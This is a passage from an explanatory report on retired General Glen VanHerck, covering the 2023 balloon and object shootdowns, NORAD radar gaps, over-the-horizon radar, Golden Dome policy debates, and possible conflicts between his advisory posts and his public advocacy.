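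The debris argument is convincing for Montana but weak for the Bering Sea. Shallow water off South Carolina made recovery easier, and the extra days gave the military more intelligence. But the simplest explanation for why the balloon wasn't shot down in the first few days is that nobody with the authority to order a shot had asked for one. Senator Roger Wicker, the committee's senior Republican, established that VanHerck would have had options ready on January 28. Four days after the hearing, Austin wrote to Wicker that he had known of the balloon since January 27. According to the *Wicker Statement on Latest Chinese Spy Balloon Revelations*, released by the senator's office, the letter made clear that Austin never requested options to shoot it down over Alaska.

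Wicker told VanHerck that he had taken "the right steps," and most of the blame went to his superiors. VanHerck did not say at the public hearing whether he had recommended shooting the balloon down. The episode fits poorly with his argument that days of warning lead to better decisions, because leaders had days of warning and four passed before he and the Defense Secretary discussed the balloon.

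### Three more objects and the radar filters

Fighters shot down three more objects in the eight days after the balloon. The first was flying at 40,000 feet off northern Alaska. NORAD detected it on February 9, according to Rev's *Pentagon holds briefing after downing flying object over Alaska Transcript* (2023), and a fighter destroyed it the next day. A fighter shot down the second over Canada's Yukon on February 11. An F-16 shot down the third over Lake Huron on February 12, at about 20,000 feet, according to the Department of Defense's *Statement on Today's Actions by North American Aerospace Defense Command* (2023).

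NORAD appears to have lost track of the Lake Huron object for several hours. On the afternoon of February 11, it had a radar contact about 70 miles north of the Montana border, and VanHerck sent F-15s from Portland, Oregon. They arrived shortly before dark and found nothing. The jets lacked the data link that would have passed the ground radar's track to their sensors. The ground operators then lost the contact. Hours later, an intermittent track appeared farther east, approaching Wisconsin. VanHerck thought it was probably the same object, but he had not confirmed it.

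VanHerck judged that none of the three was a military threat, so again the decision to fire was not his. Reporters asked why the government had let a known Chinese spy balloon cross the continent but shot down unknown objects within a day or so. Melissa Dalton, an assistant secretary of defense, answered that the balloon had flown well above airliners, while the small objects were low enough to endanger them. The distinction is fair, though public alarm over the balloon must have made waiting harder. Asked whether he had ruled out extraterrestrials, VanHerck said, "I haven't ruled out anything." By March he had recovered none of the three objects, and Senator Tim Kaine noted that officials were generally describing them as commercial or benign.

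NORAD found them partly because it had changed its radar settings. An object moving toward a radar returns an echo at a slightly higher frequency than the radar sent out, and an object moving away returns one at a slightly lower frequency. The size of this change, the Doppler shift, gives the object's speed along the line to the radar. For a radar that transmits at 1.3 gigahertz, an airliner approaching at 500 miles per hour shifts the echo by about 1,900 hertz, while an object approaching at 100 miles per hour shifts it by about 390.

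To remove clutter such as rain and birds, radar operators set what VanHerck called "velocity gates", which discard echoes from anything moving below a chosen speed. A balloon moves with the wind, so it can fall below the gate. A small one also reflects little energy, which makes its echo hard to separate from noise. After the Chinese balloon, NORAD adjusted some of the gates to let slower objects through. As a result, operators see more clutter, and NORAD sends fighters after more objects that turn out to be harmless.

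At the February 12 briefing, a reporter pointed out that the administration had told Congress about the Chinese balloons the previous August and asked why NORAD hadn't changed the gates then. VanHerck replied that NORAD had not seen a need to. Dalton added that analysts had understood the earlier flights mostly in retrospect. Neither answer is very satisfying, because intelligence officials had also briefed NORTHCOM.

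The failure to detect earlier balloons was more serious. At least three Chinese balloons had crossed American airspace under President Trump and one early in Biden's term, according to PBS's *White House holds briefing following poll showing lack of support*. "I will tell you that we did not detect those threats," VanHerck said on February 6. He called it a "domain awareness gap" and said that the intelligence agencies had told his command about the balloons afterwards. Most of those flights came before NORAD's sectors were using Pathfinder, VanHerck's program for finding objects in discarded radar data. However, he credited a change of radar settings with revealing the small objects in 2023. He did not mention the program at the two briefings, where he used the name Pathfinder only for a Navy survey ship that was mapping the wreckage.

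### Over-the-horizon radar

VanHerck had been asking for a different kind of radar since well before the balloon. Most radars send signals in straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides anything low and distant. A radar at ground level can detect an aircraft at 30,000 feet from roughly 245 miles away, but a cruise missile at 300 feet from only about 25 miles, which leaves almost no time to respond.

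Over-the-horizon radar gets around this by using the ionosphere, a layer of electrically charged gas high in the atmosphere. The transmitter sends high-frequency radio waves upward at a shallow angle. The ionosphere bends them back down far beyond the horizon, where they strike aircraft, ships and the surface. A tiny part of the energy returns by the same route to a receiver. A nearby transmitter would drown out these faint echoes, so the transmitter and receiver need separate sites. In Oregon they will be about 125 miles apart, according to *Over-the-Horizon-Radar*, an Army Corps of Engineers presentation (Shirley, 2026).

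Operators of over-the-horizon radar have to keep adjusting its frequency because the ionosphere changes with the time of day and the sun's activity. The positions it gives are usually too rough to guide an interceptor. VanHerck told lawmakers in May 2023 that the radar was "not the end-all, be-all" because his forces also had to pass on what it found quickly enough to act, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *over-the-horizon*.

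The balloon helped VanHerck's case for over-the-horizon radar politically more than technically. It flew so high that the horizon was a minor problem, and over-the-horizon radars also rely on a target's speed to distinguish it from the background. Defense Daily reported that the Air Force had to include an add-on for stratospheric balloons in its request. The argument about cruise missiles that VanHerck had made as a nominee was still stronger.

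In March 2023 the Air Force asked for $423.6 million to develop the homeland radars in fiscal year 2024, according to its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2023). It had budgeted nothing for them the year before. Inside Defense reported a plan for four radars, in the Northeast, the Northwest and Alaska, with one facing south. Canada had also committed to building its own.

VanHerck welcomed the money but thought the schedule was far too slow. He asked Congress for another $55 million for a test radar, which he hoped would cut the wait from eight or ten years to four or five. He also wanted Canada to speed up.

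Congress went further in its defense act for fiscal year 2024, which called for up to six radars, according to Defense Daily's *Air Force Over-the-Horizon Radars Facing Delays*. But the program lost its fiscal 2024 funding in June 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Plans to Start Building New Over-the-Horizon Radars in Oregon*. In April 2025 the Air Force chose Oregon for the first two radars. That September the Bureau of Land Management set aside almost 5,000 acres for the project, according to Ehrlich's *Air Force eyes rural Oregon for radar defense system* (2025).

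As of April 2026, the Corps of Engineers hoped to award a construction contract between July and September 2027, as part of a program of about $500 million, and aimed to finish by the end of 2028. The contract covers roads, foundations and buildings, and a separate contractor will install the radar. In June 2026 the Air Force was still asking companies for ideas on how to buy and field the system, according to Shephard's *US, Canada advance with over-the-horizon radar programmes to close NORAD surveillance gaps*. The United States will probably miss VanHerck's faster schedule, which would have produced a radar in 2027 or 2028.

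On June 22, 2026, Canada announced a C$2.5 billion contract with BAE Systems Australia to build an Arctic over-the-horizon radar. Arthur (2026), in *Canada to plug surveillance gaps with Aussie over-the-horizon radar*, put the value to Australia at about US$1.75 billion.

### The handover to Guillot

The Senate committee's chairman, Jack Reed, said at the March 2023 hearing that it would be VanHerck's last appearance there as commander. VanHerck stayed for almost eleven more months. Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama, who questioned him that day about the balloon, was blocking the Senate's usual quick approval of senior military promotions. He was protesting a Pentagon policy that paid travel costs for service members who went to another state for an abortion. The block delayed the promotions of hundreds of officers, including Guillot.

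Tuberville dropped his hold on senior military promotions in December 2023, and the Senate confirmed Guillot that month. Guillot received his fourth star and took over both commands on February 5, 2024. VanHerck retired from the Air Force later that year, after more than 36 years as an officer.

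## Advisory posts and public arguments since retirement

VanHerck took his first advisory post in August 2024, less than seven months after giving up his commands. He has since taken on more than a dozen, some with research and policy bodies and others with companies that sell to the military or advise firms that do. Over the same period, he has argued in articles, interviews and talks that the United States cannot properly defend its own territory. He supports Golden Dome, the homeland missile defense program that President Trump ordered in January 2025, but thinks the Pentagon has to sort out its data before it buys new weapons.

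### The posts

VanHerck's first post was a seat on the advisory board of the Canada Institute, which researches relations between the United States and Canada. Its director, Christopher Sands, wanted his advice as the institute did more work on continental defense, according to the Wilson Center's *General Glen D. VanHerck (ret.) joins the Canada Institute's Advisory Board* (2024). The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) develops air and missile defenses for the Pentagon. The National Defense University educates senior officers. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance is a nonprofit that campaigns for missile defense. VanHerck was a guest at one of its discussions a week before the 2024 election, according to its *Missile Defense Policy Transcript* (2024). He joined its board in October 2025, according to the alliance's *Glen VanHerck*.

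Among the companies, WestExec Advisors (2025) advises business leaders on geopolitical risk and helps clients who develop security technology. Camgian (2025), in Mississippi, makes AI software for defense. C Speed (2025), in New York State, designs and makes radars. D-Fend, with offices in Israel and Virginia, sells a system that takes over a hostile drone by radio and lands it (D-Fend Solutions, *Former USNORTHCOM and NORAD Commander Adds Strategic Defense Expertise*, 2025).

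VanHerck also runs a consultancy, Glen VanHerck Advisors, in Bonne Terre, Missouri. Stellar Solutions' *Glen D. VanHerck* lists him as an adviser to the company, and DEFCON AI's *General (Retired) Glen VanHerck* lists him as an adviser to DEFCON AI and Red Cell Partners. Neither gives a date for these roles. His smaller roles include a seat on the board of his hometown bank.

| Body | Role | Start | Latest evidence |
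|---|---|---|---|
| Glen VanHerck Advisors | Principal | Not public | Biography from after September 2025 |
| Canada Institute, Wilson Center | Advisory board | August 2024 | Undated profile |
| WestExec Advisors | Principal | January 2025 | Appointment notice |
| Camgian | Senior national security advisor | April 2025 | Appointment notice |
| Johns Hopkins APL | Senior advisor, homeland defense | June 2025 | Biography from after September 2025 |
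| C Speed | Board of directors | July 2025 | Appointment notice |
| Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance | Board of directors | October 2025 | Board member's profile |
| D-Fend Solutions | Advisory board | October 2025 | Appointment notice |
| National Defense University | Senior fellow | Not public | Biography from after September 2025 |

IDGA's *Chairman*, a biography for a conference that VanHerck chaired, is the best guide to which posts are current. It dates from September 2025 or later, because it uses the name Department of War, which the Pentagon adopted that month. It lists his consultancy, the National Defense University, Johns Hopkins and a council at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. It omits the Canada Institute, but it also omits the missile defense alliance, so an omission is weak evidence that he has left a post. The appointment notices don't show whether he still works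 with WestExec, Camgian, C Speed or D-Fend.

### "The U.S. Homeland Stands Unguarded"

In a November 2024 article for the Wall Street Journal, VanHerck and Pete Fesler argued that the country relied on a small number of people with equipment "largely designed and bought in the 1970s and 80s" and had no clear plan to replace it. Gammons (2025) quoted the passage with approval in *Fortifying America's Iron Dome*. Gammons, who commanded an air defense battalion on the mission that protects Washington, wrote that even the capital's systems had barely changed in about 20 years.

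In a public interview in May 2025, transcribed by The Washington Times (2025), VanHerck said the United States had 44 ground-based interceptors against long-range ballistic missiles and planned to have 64. Engineers designed the system to counter missiles from rogue states (CSIS, 2025). If commanders fired two interceptors at each warhead, 44 would cover 22 warheads, which might be enough for a small North Korean attack but not for a large Russian one.

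The gap is wider for hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver in flight. Some are gliders released from rockets, and others are cruise missiles with their own engines. VanHerck said the commander of NORAD and NORTHCOM had orders to defend only against the cruise missiles, and that his own ability to stop any hypersonic weapon had been "near zero."

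He cared even more about warning. NORAD has to tell leaders what is coming, and whether it is an attack, so that they can keep the government functioning and ensure the nuclear forces survive. If NORAD can't track a weapon, leaders lose the time they need to do this. At a Mitchell Institute webinar in September 2025, he said that warning of hypersonic attacks would be valuable even if Golden Dome did nothing else, according to the Washington Examiner's *Former Northern Command leader warns of ‘incredible gaps’ in homeland defense*.

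His most public example was the drones that flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia on 17 nights in December 2023, while he was still in command. The Air Force moved some of its F-22 fighters elsewhere, and VanHerck sent fighters, helicopters and airborne radar aircraft to help identify the drones. NORAD's own radars could not detect drones that people on the ground could see, according to CBS News' *How the U.S. is confronting the threat posed by drones*, a *60 Minutes* report from March 2025.

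Nobody has publicly established who flew the drones. A senior Biden official told *60 Minutes* that the operators were probably hobbyists. VanHerck disagreed because of the number of flights, the size of some of the drones and how long the flights continued. General Mark Kelly, who watched from a roof at Langley, said the largest were the size of a small car. That makes hobbyists unlikely, but it isn't evidence of a foreign government, and VanHerck said only that there could be a foreign connection. His point about the radars is better supported, since his successor, Guillot, told the program that standard radars would probably still miss a low-flying swarm.

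VanHerck also blamed the law. He later said he had asked to collect signals passively at Langley, to learn more about the drones and find their operators, but had run into the same limit on domestic intelligence collection that had applied to the balloon. He wanted Congress to reconsider that limit, or at least openly accept the risk of keeping it.

He also thinks the Pentagon has promised the same forces to too many combatant commands. In the Mitchell Institute's *Solution Vector*, a podcast from autumn 2025, he recalled that NORAD had more than 1,500 fighters in the 1970s. Today it has far fewer, and several commands plan to use the same aircraft in a crisis. He wanted the country's top leaders to take part in war games themselves so that they would have to set priorities among the commands before a real crisis.

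Beyond interceptors, VanHerck wants the country to be able to "take a punch in the nose" from a cyberattack or conventional strike and keep fighting, as TWZ's *Homeland Needs To Be Able To Survive A “Punch In The Nose”* reported. He says about 80 percent of critical infrastructure is outside federal control, and he thinks ports, power companies and other owners will have to defend themselves against small drones.

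### A common data layer

VanHerck set out his plan for Golden Dome's data in late September 2025, in a discussion transcribed as the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Virtual CRT Golden Clouds*. The plan extends what he had tried in the GIDE trials. He complained that his command center had contained 14 separate systems that did not exchange data, so his staff had to combine the information themselves.

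VanHerck thinks connecting the systems directly to each other would be unworkable. Linking every pair of 14 systems takes 91 connections, and a fifteenth system would need 14 more. If each system instead sends its data to a shared store, 14 connections are enough, and a new system adds only one.

In his design, every sensor first sends its data to this "common data layer." The sensors include military and civilian radars, satellites, underwater listening devices and allies' equipment. The layer is a set of linked data stores in different places, so an attack on one doesn't disable the rest. Users can retrieve only the data they are cleared to see.

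Applications would then draw on the layer to combine sensor reports, as Pathfinder does, rank the threats, and recommend a weapon for each, and a person would decide whether to fire. A satellite's track of a hypersonic missile, for instance, might direct an interceptor on the ground. Several companies would build the layer and several would build the applications, but the government would own the data so that no contractor could lock the others out.

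Old equipment would stay in use, including the command system for today's ground-based interceptors, which would keep running them while passing its data to the layer and receiving data from other sensors. General Charles Flynn, a retired Army commander who joined the discussion, wanted to start with cheap new sensors and bring in the old systems later. VanHerck replied that there was no time for that before the president's deadline.

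He argued that the technology already exists and that the obstacles are "culture, policy, and law." His example was the 2021 evacuation from Afghanistan. The first evacuees he met in Texas carried their details on yellow legal paper because the departments' computer systems could not share records. He said that in about six weeks, officials arranged for details entered once in Afghanistan to fill every department's system.

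This is good evidence that departments can share records when they have to. Missile defense is harder because a one-minute delay does little harm with a passenger's record, but a missile flying at a mile a second travels 60 miles in that time. Riki Ellison, the alliance's founder, raised the problem of delay, and VanHerck had suggested that spreading out the data stores would reduce some of it. Owning the data may also cost more than VanHerck implied. Justin Cunningham, a Space Force officer in the audience, said senior leaders hesitate when they see what contractors charge for data rights.

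### How much a person can decide

VanHerck said in 2021 that humans would make all the decisions, and in 2025 he still wanted a human to pull the trigger. But he also said, "A human cannot process all of that data in real time." The person deciding would therefore depend on the software's output to know what is happening.

The time available depends on the weapon's speed and how far away it is detected. A cruise missile flying at 550 miles per hour that first appears on radar 25 miles away arrives in under three minutes. If NORAD detects it 1,000 miles away, as VanHerck hopes over-the-horizon radar will allow, it has nearly two hours to send a fighter to look. A hypersonic weapon moving at a mile a second would cover the same distance in about 17 minutes, which is enough time for an officer to question a recommendation but probably not to investigate it.

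Interceptors in space would leave an officer the least time to decide. One use for them is to hit a long-range missile while its engines are still burning, a phase that lasts roughly three to five minutes. Detection and the interceptor's flight take up most of that time. The officer could approve the software's choice or stop an obvious mistake, but could hardly form an independent view.

VanHerck warned that in a large attack, an enemy might send decoys first to use up the defenders' interceptors. If software has to pick out the real warheads from dozens of objects, an officer who can't examine each one will mostly approve its list. The decisions that still need human judgment would come earlier, such as which sites to protect, how certain the software must be, and when to hold fire. VanHerck complained that the government had not even settled which sites to protect. Having a person authorize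 fire is still worthwhile, especially against slow or unidentified objects, where a mistake could bring down an airliner, but it is a much weaker safeguard in a mass attack.

In both long discussions that autumn, VanHerck treated AI as a military tool and raised none of its wider risks. He appears to have come closest in *“Iron Dome” for America* (National Interest, 2025), which lists AI among the reasons that threats to the homeland will grow. His Washington Times interviewer credited him with an article in that magazine, probably this one.

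### Whether Golden Dome is affordable

Trump said Golden Dome would cost about $175 billion, work in less than three years and stop nearly every missile. Critics doubted this from the start. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Trump's Iron Dome for America is ambitious* (2025) argued that near-perfect protection of the whole country is not feasible and that new defenses should cover military assets instead. Fetter and Wright (2025) noted in *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?* that Israel's success against Iranian missiles in 2024 had renewed interest in missile defense. But the United States is more than 450 times Israel's size, and Brookings calculated that similar coverage would take tens of thousands of Iron Dome batteries. Golden Dome would use other weapons, but the comparison shows how poorly Israel's experience transfers to the United States.

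VanHerck agreed with much of this. He had already rejected continent-wide defense while he was commander, and he now said no system could stop 4,000 nuclear missiles. He wanted the sites that the government chose to protect to have concealment, deception and stronger buildings as well as missiles. He also objected to firing $3 million missiles at $10,000 drones.

VanHerck said that current missile defenses, with additions against cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, could provide a basic capability within Trump's term, but that weapons in space, which do not yet exist, could not. He would continue to fund research on space weapons but put the early effort elsewhere.

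His smaller first stage is more believable than the president's promise, but the cost objection still applies because he also said that other layers of the defense would require space-based capabilities. He called these expensive but realistic and gave no figure, so his plan may only postpone the largest expense.

### Whether it would make nuclear war more likely

Nuclear deterrence between major powers works because each can retaliate after being attacked. If the United States could destroy most of a rival's missiles in a first strike and shoot down the few that remained, the rival might build more missiles or plan to launch them sooner in a crisis. Critics of missile defense have long made this argument, and limiting American defenses to threats from rogue states was one way to reassure Russia and China. Golden Dome also aims to stop attacks by major powers.

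VanHerck thinks stability is already eroding because of a gap in deterrence against conventional attacks, which worried him as commander. He argues that if the country could survive such attacks, an enemy would need a large nuclear strike to achieve its aims, and the certainty of nuclear retaliation would deter that strike.

This is a good argument for defending a limited number of sites against cruise missiles, because such a defense would leave Russia able to retaliate with thousands of warheads. The argument is weaker for interceptors in space, particularly with China, whose arsenal is much smaller. Chinese planners would also have to prepare for what the system might become, whatever Washington said about its purpose.

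VanHerck made that reassurance harder by saying that Golden Dome should include a plan for deceiving adversaries about its design, which he expected officials to keep secret. Deception might stop an enemy from finding weak points, but it would also give a nervous rival reason to assume that the defense was stronger than it looked.

### The program in 2026

In late 2025, VanHerck worried mainly that policy on Golden Dome lagged behind the engineering. General Mike Guetlein, who runs the program, took a design to the White House that September. But VanHerck said companies still had many questions because no one had decided how many interceptors to buy or what to defend. He also thought Guetlein needed real authority over the military services, or they would keep refusing his requests.

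CSIS's *Golden Dome One Year In* (2026) noted that the program's merits, feasibility and scope were still in dispute a year after Trump's order. Melissa Dalton, who had briefed reporters beside VanHerck in 2023 after the balloon incident, spoke at that event. At a House hearing in April, the Pentagon defended the program by pointing to the pace and scale of the threat, according to the Department of War's *Golden Dome Will Protect Homeland, Provide Layered Defense, Leaders Say* (2026). Guetlein said that month that Golden Dome would be operational by summer 2028, according to the Washington Examiner's *Golden Dome will be operational by summer 2028*. That is close to Trump's original deadline.

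Guetlein also conceded that the program lacked public support. He told reporters in Norfolk, Virginia, that secrecy had kept people from hearing what was going on, according to Breaking Defense (2026). By August he was concerned about funding. *The Challenge of Funding Golden Dome* (Albon, 2026) reported that doubt over the Pentagon's $350 billion request under reconciliation, a special budget procedure in Congress, could slow the work.

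VanHerck said in September 2025 that Guetlein and Guillot's vision for Golden Dome would be impossible without pooled global data and effective use of AI, including large language models. Flynn wanted AI agents in the early design because they could work continuously. These are the views of two retired generals, not an official plan, and they leave open how much of the firing decision the program would give to software.

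### Where his advice meets his employers' business

The clearest overlap is with Camgian, which sells Reactor, a product for "kill chain automation," or using software to speed up the steps from detecting a target to attacking it. Camgian hired VanHerck in April 2025 to help drive its strategy for Reactor and to position the company for Golden Dome. Five months later, when Ellison asked how a commander could handle so much data, VanHerck answered that companies already had kill chain automation that could help. He did not name Camgian, and neither he nor Ellison mentioned his post there in the transcript. He also praised companies doing the same work on the Mitchell Institute podcast, again without mentioning his post.

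VanHerck's role at D-Fend presents a similar problem. He says infrastructure owners should protect themselves from small drones, and D-Fend sells equipment for doing so. He made this argument at the September webinar, a month before the company announced his appointment. When he joined, he said he was committed to "supporting and promoting the adoption" of its products.

VanHerck's public arguments only partly overlap with the interests of C Speed, a radar maker. He wants better detection, and in a December 2025 interview with Inside Defense he urged the FAA and the Pentagon to coordinate on radars, according to Ground News' *VanHerck calls for FAA-Pentagon radar integration as Golden Dome takes shape*. The company could benefit from either. But he has also said that the military could learn a great deal from its existing radars by sharing their data, which is not an argument for buying new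 ones.

*60 Minutes* interviewed both VanHerck and Kelly but did not mention VanHerck's work for WestExec. The firm had named both men principals in January 2025, two months before the broadcast. The omission may be innocent, since VanHerck's remarks suggest he recorded the interview around December 2024. The Washington Examiner's coverage of the September webinar mentioned his work for Johns Hopkins but not his posts at Camgian and C Speed.

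VanHerck was promoting shared data and automated analysis in 2021, while still in uniform, and the companies probably hired him partly for that reason. His advisory posts are therefore not evidence that he changed his views for money. He also insists that the government own the data, which would limit what any contractor, including Camgian, could control. But he presents the technology as ready and blames the delay on culture, policy and law, and listeners need to know that he advises a company selling it to weigh that judgment properly.
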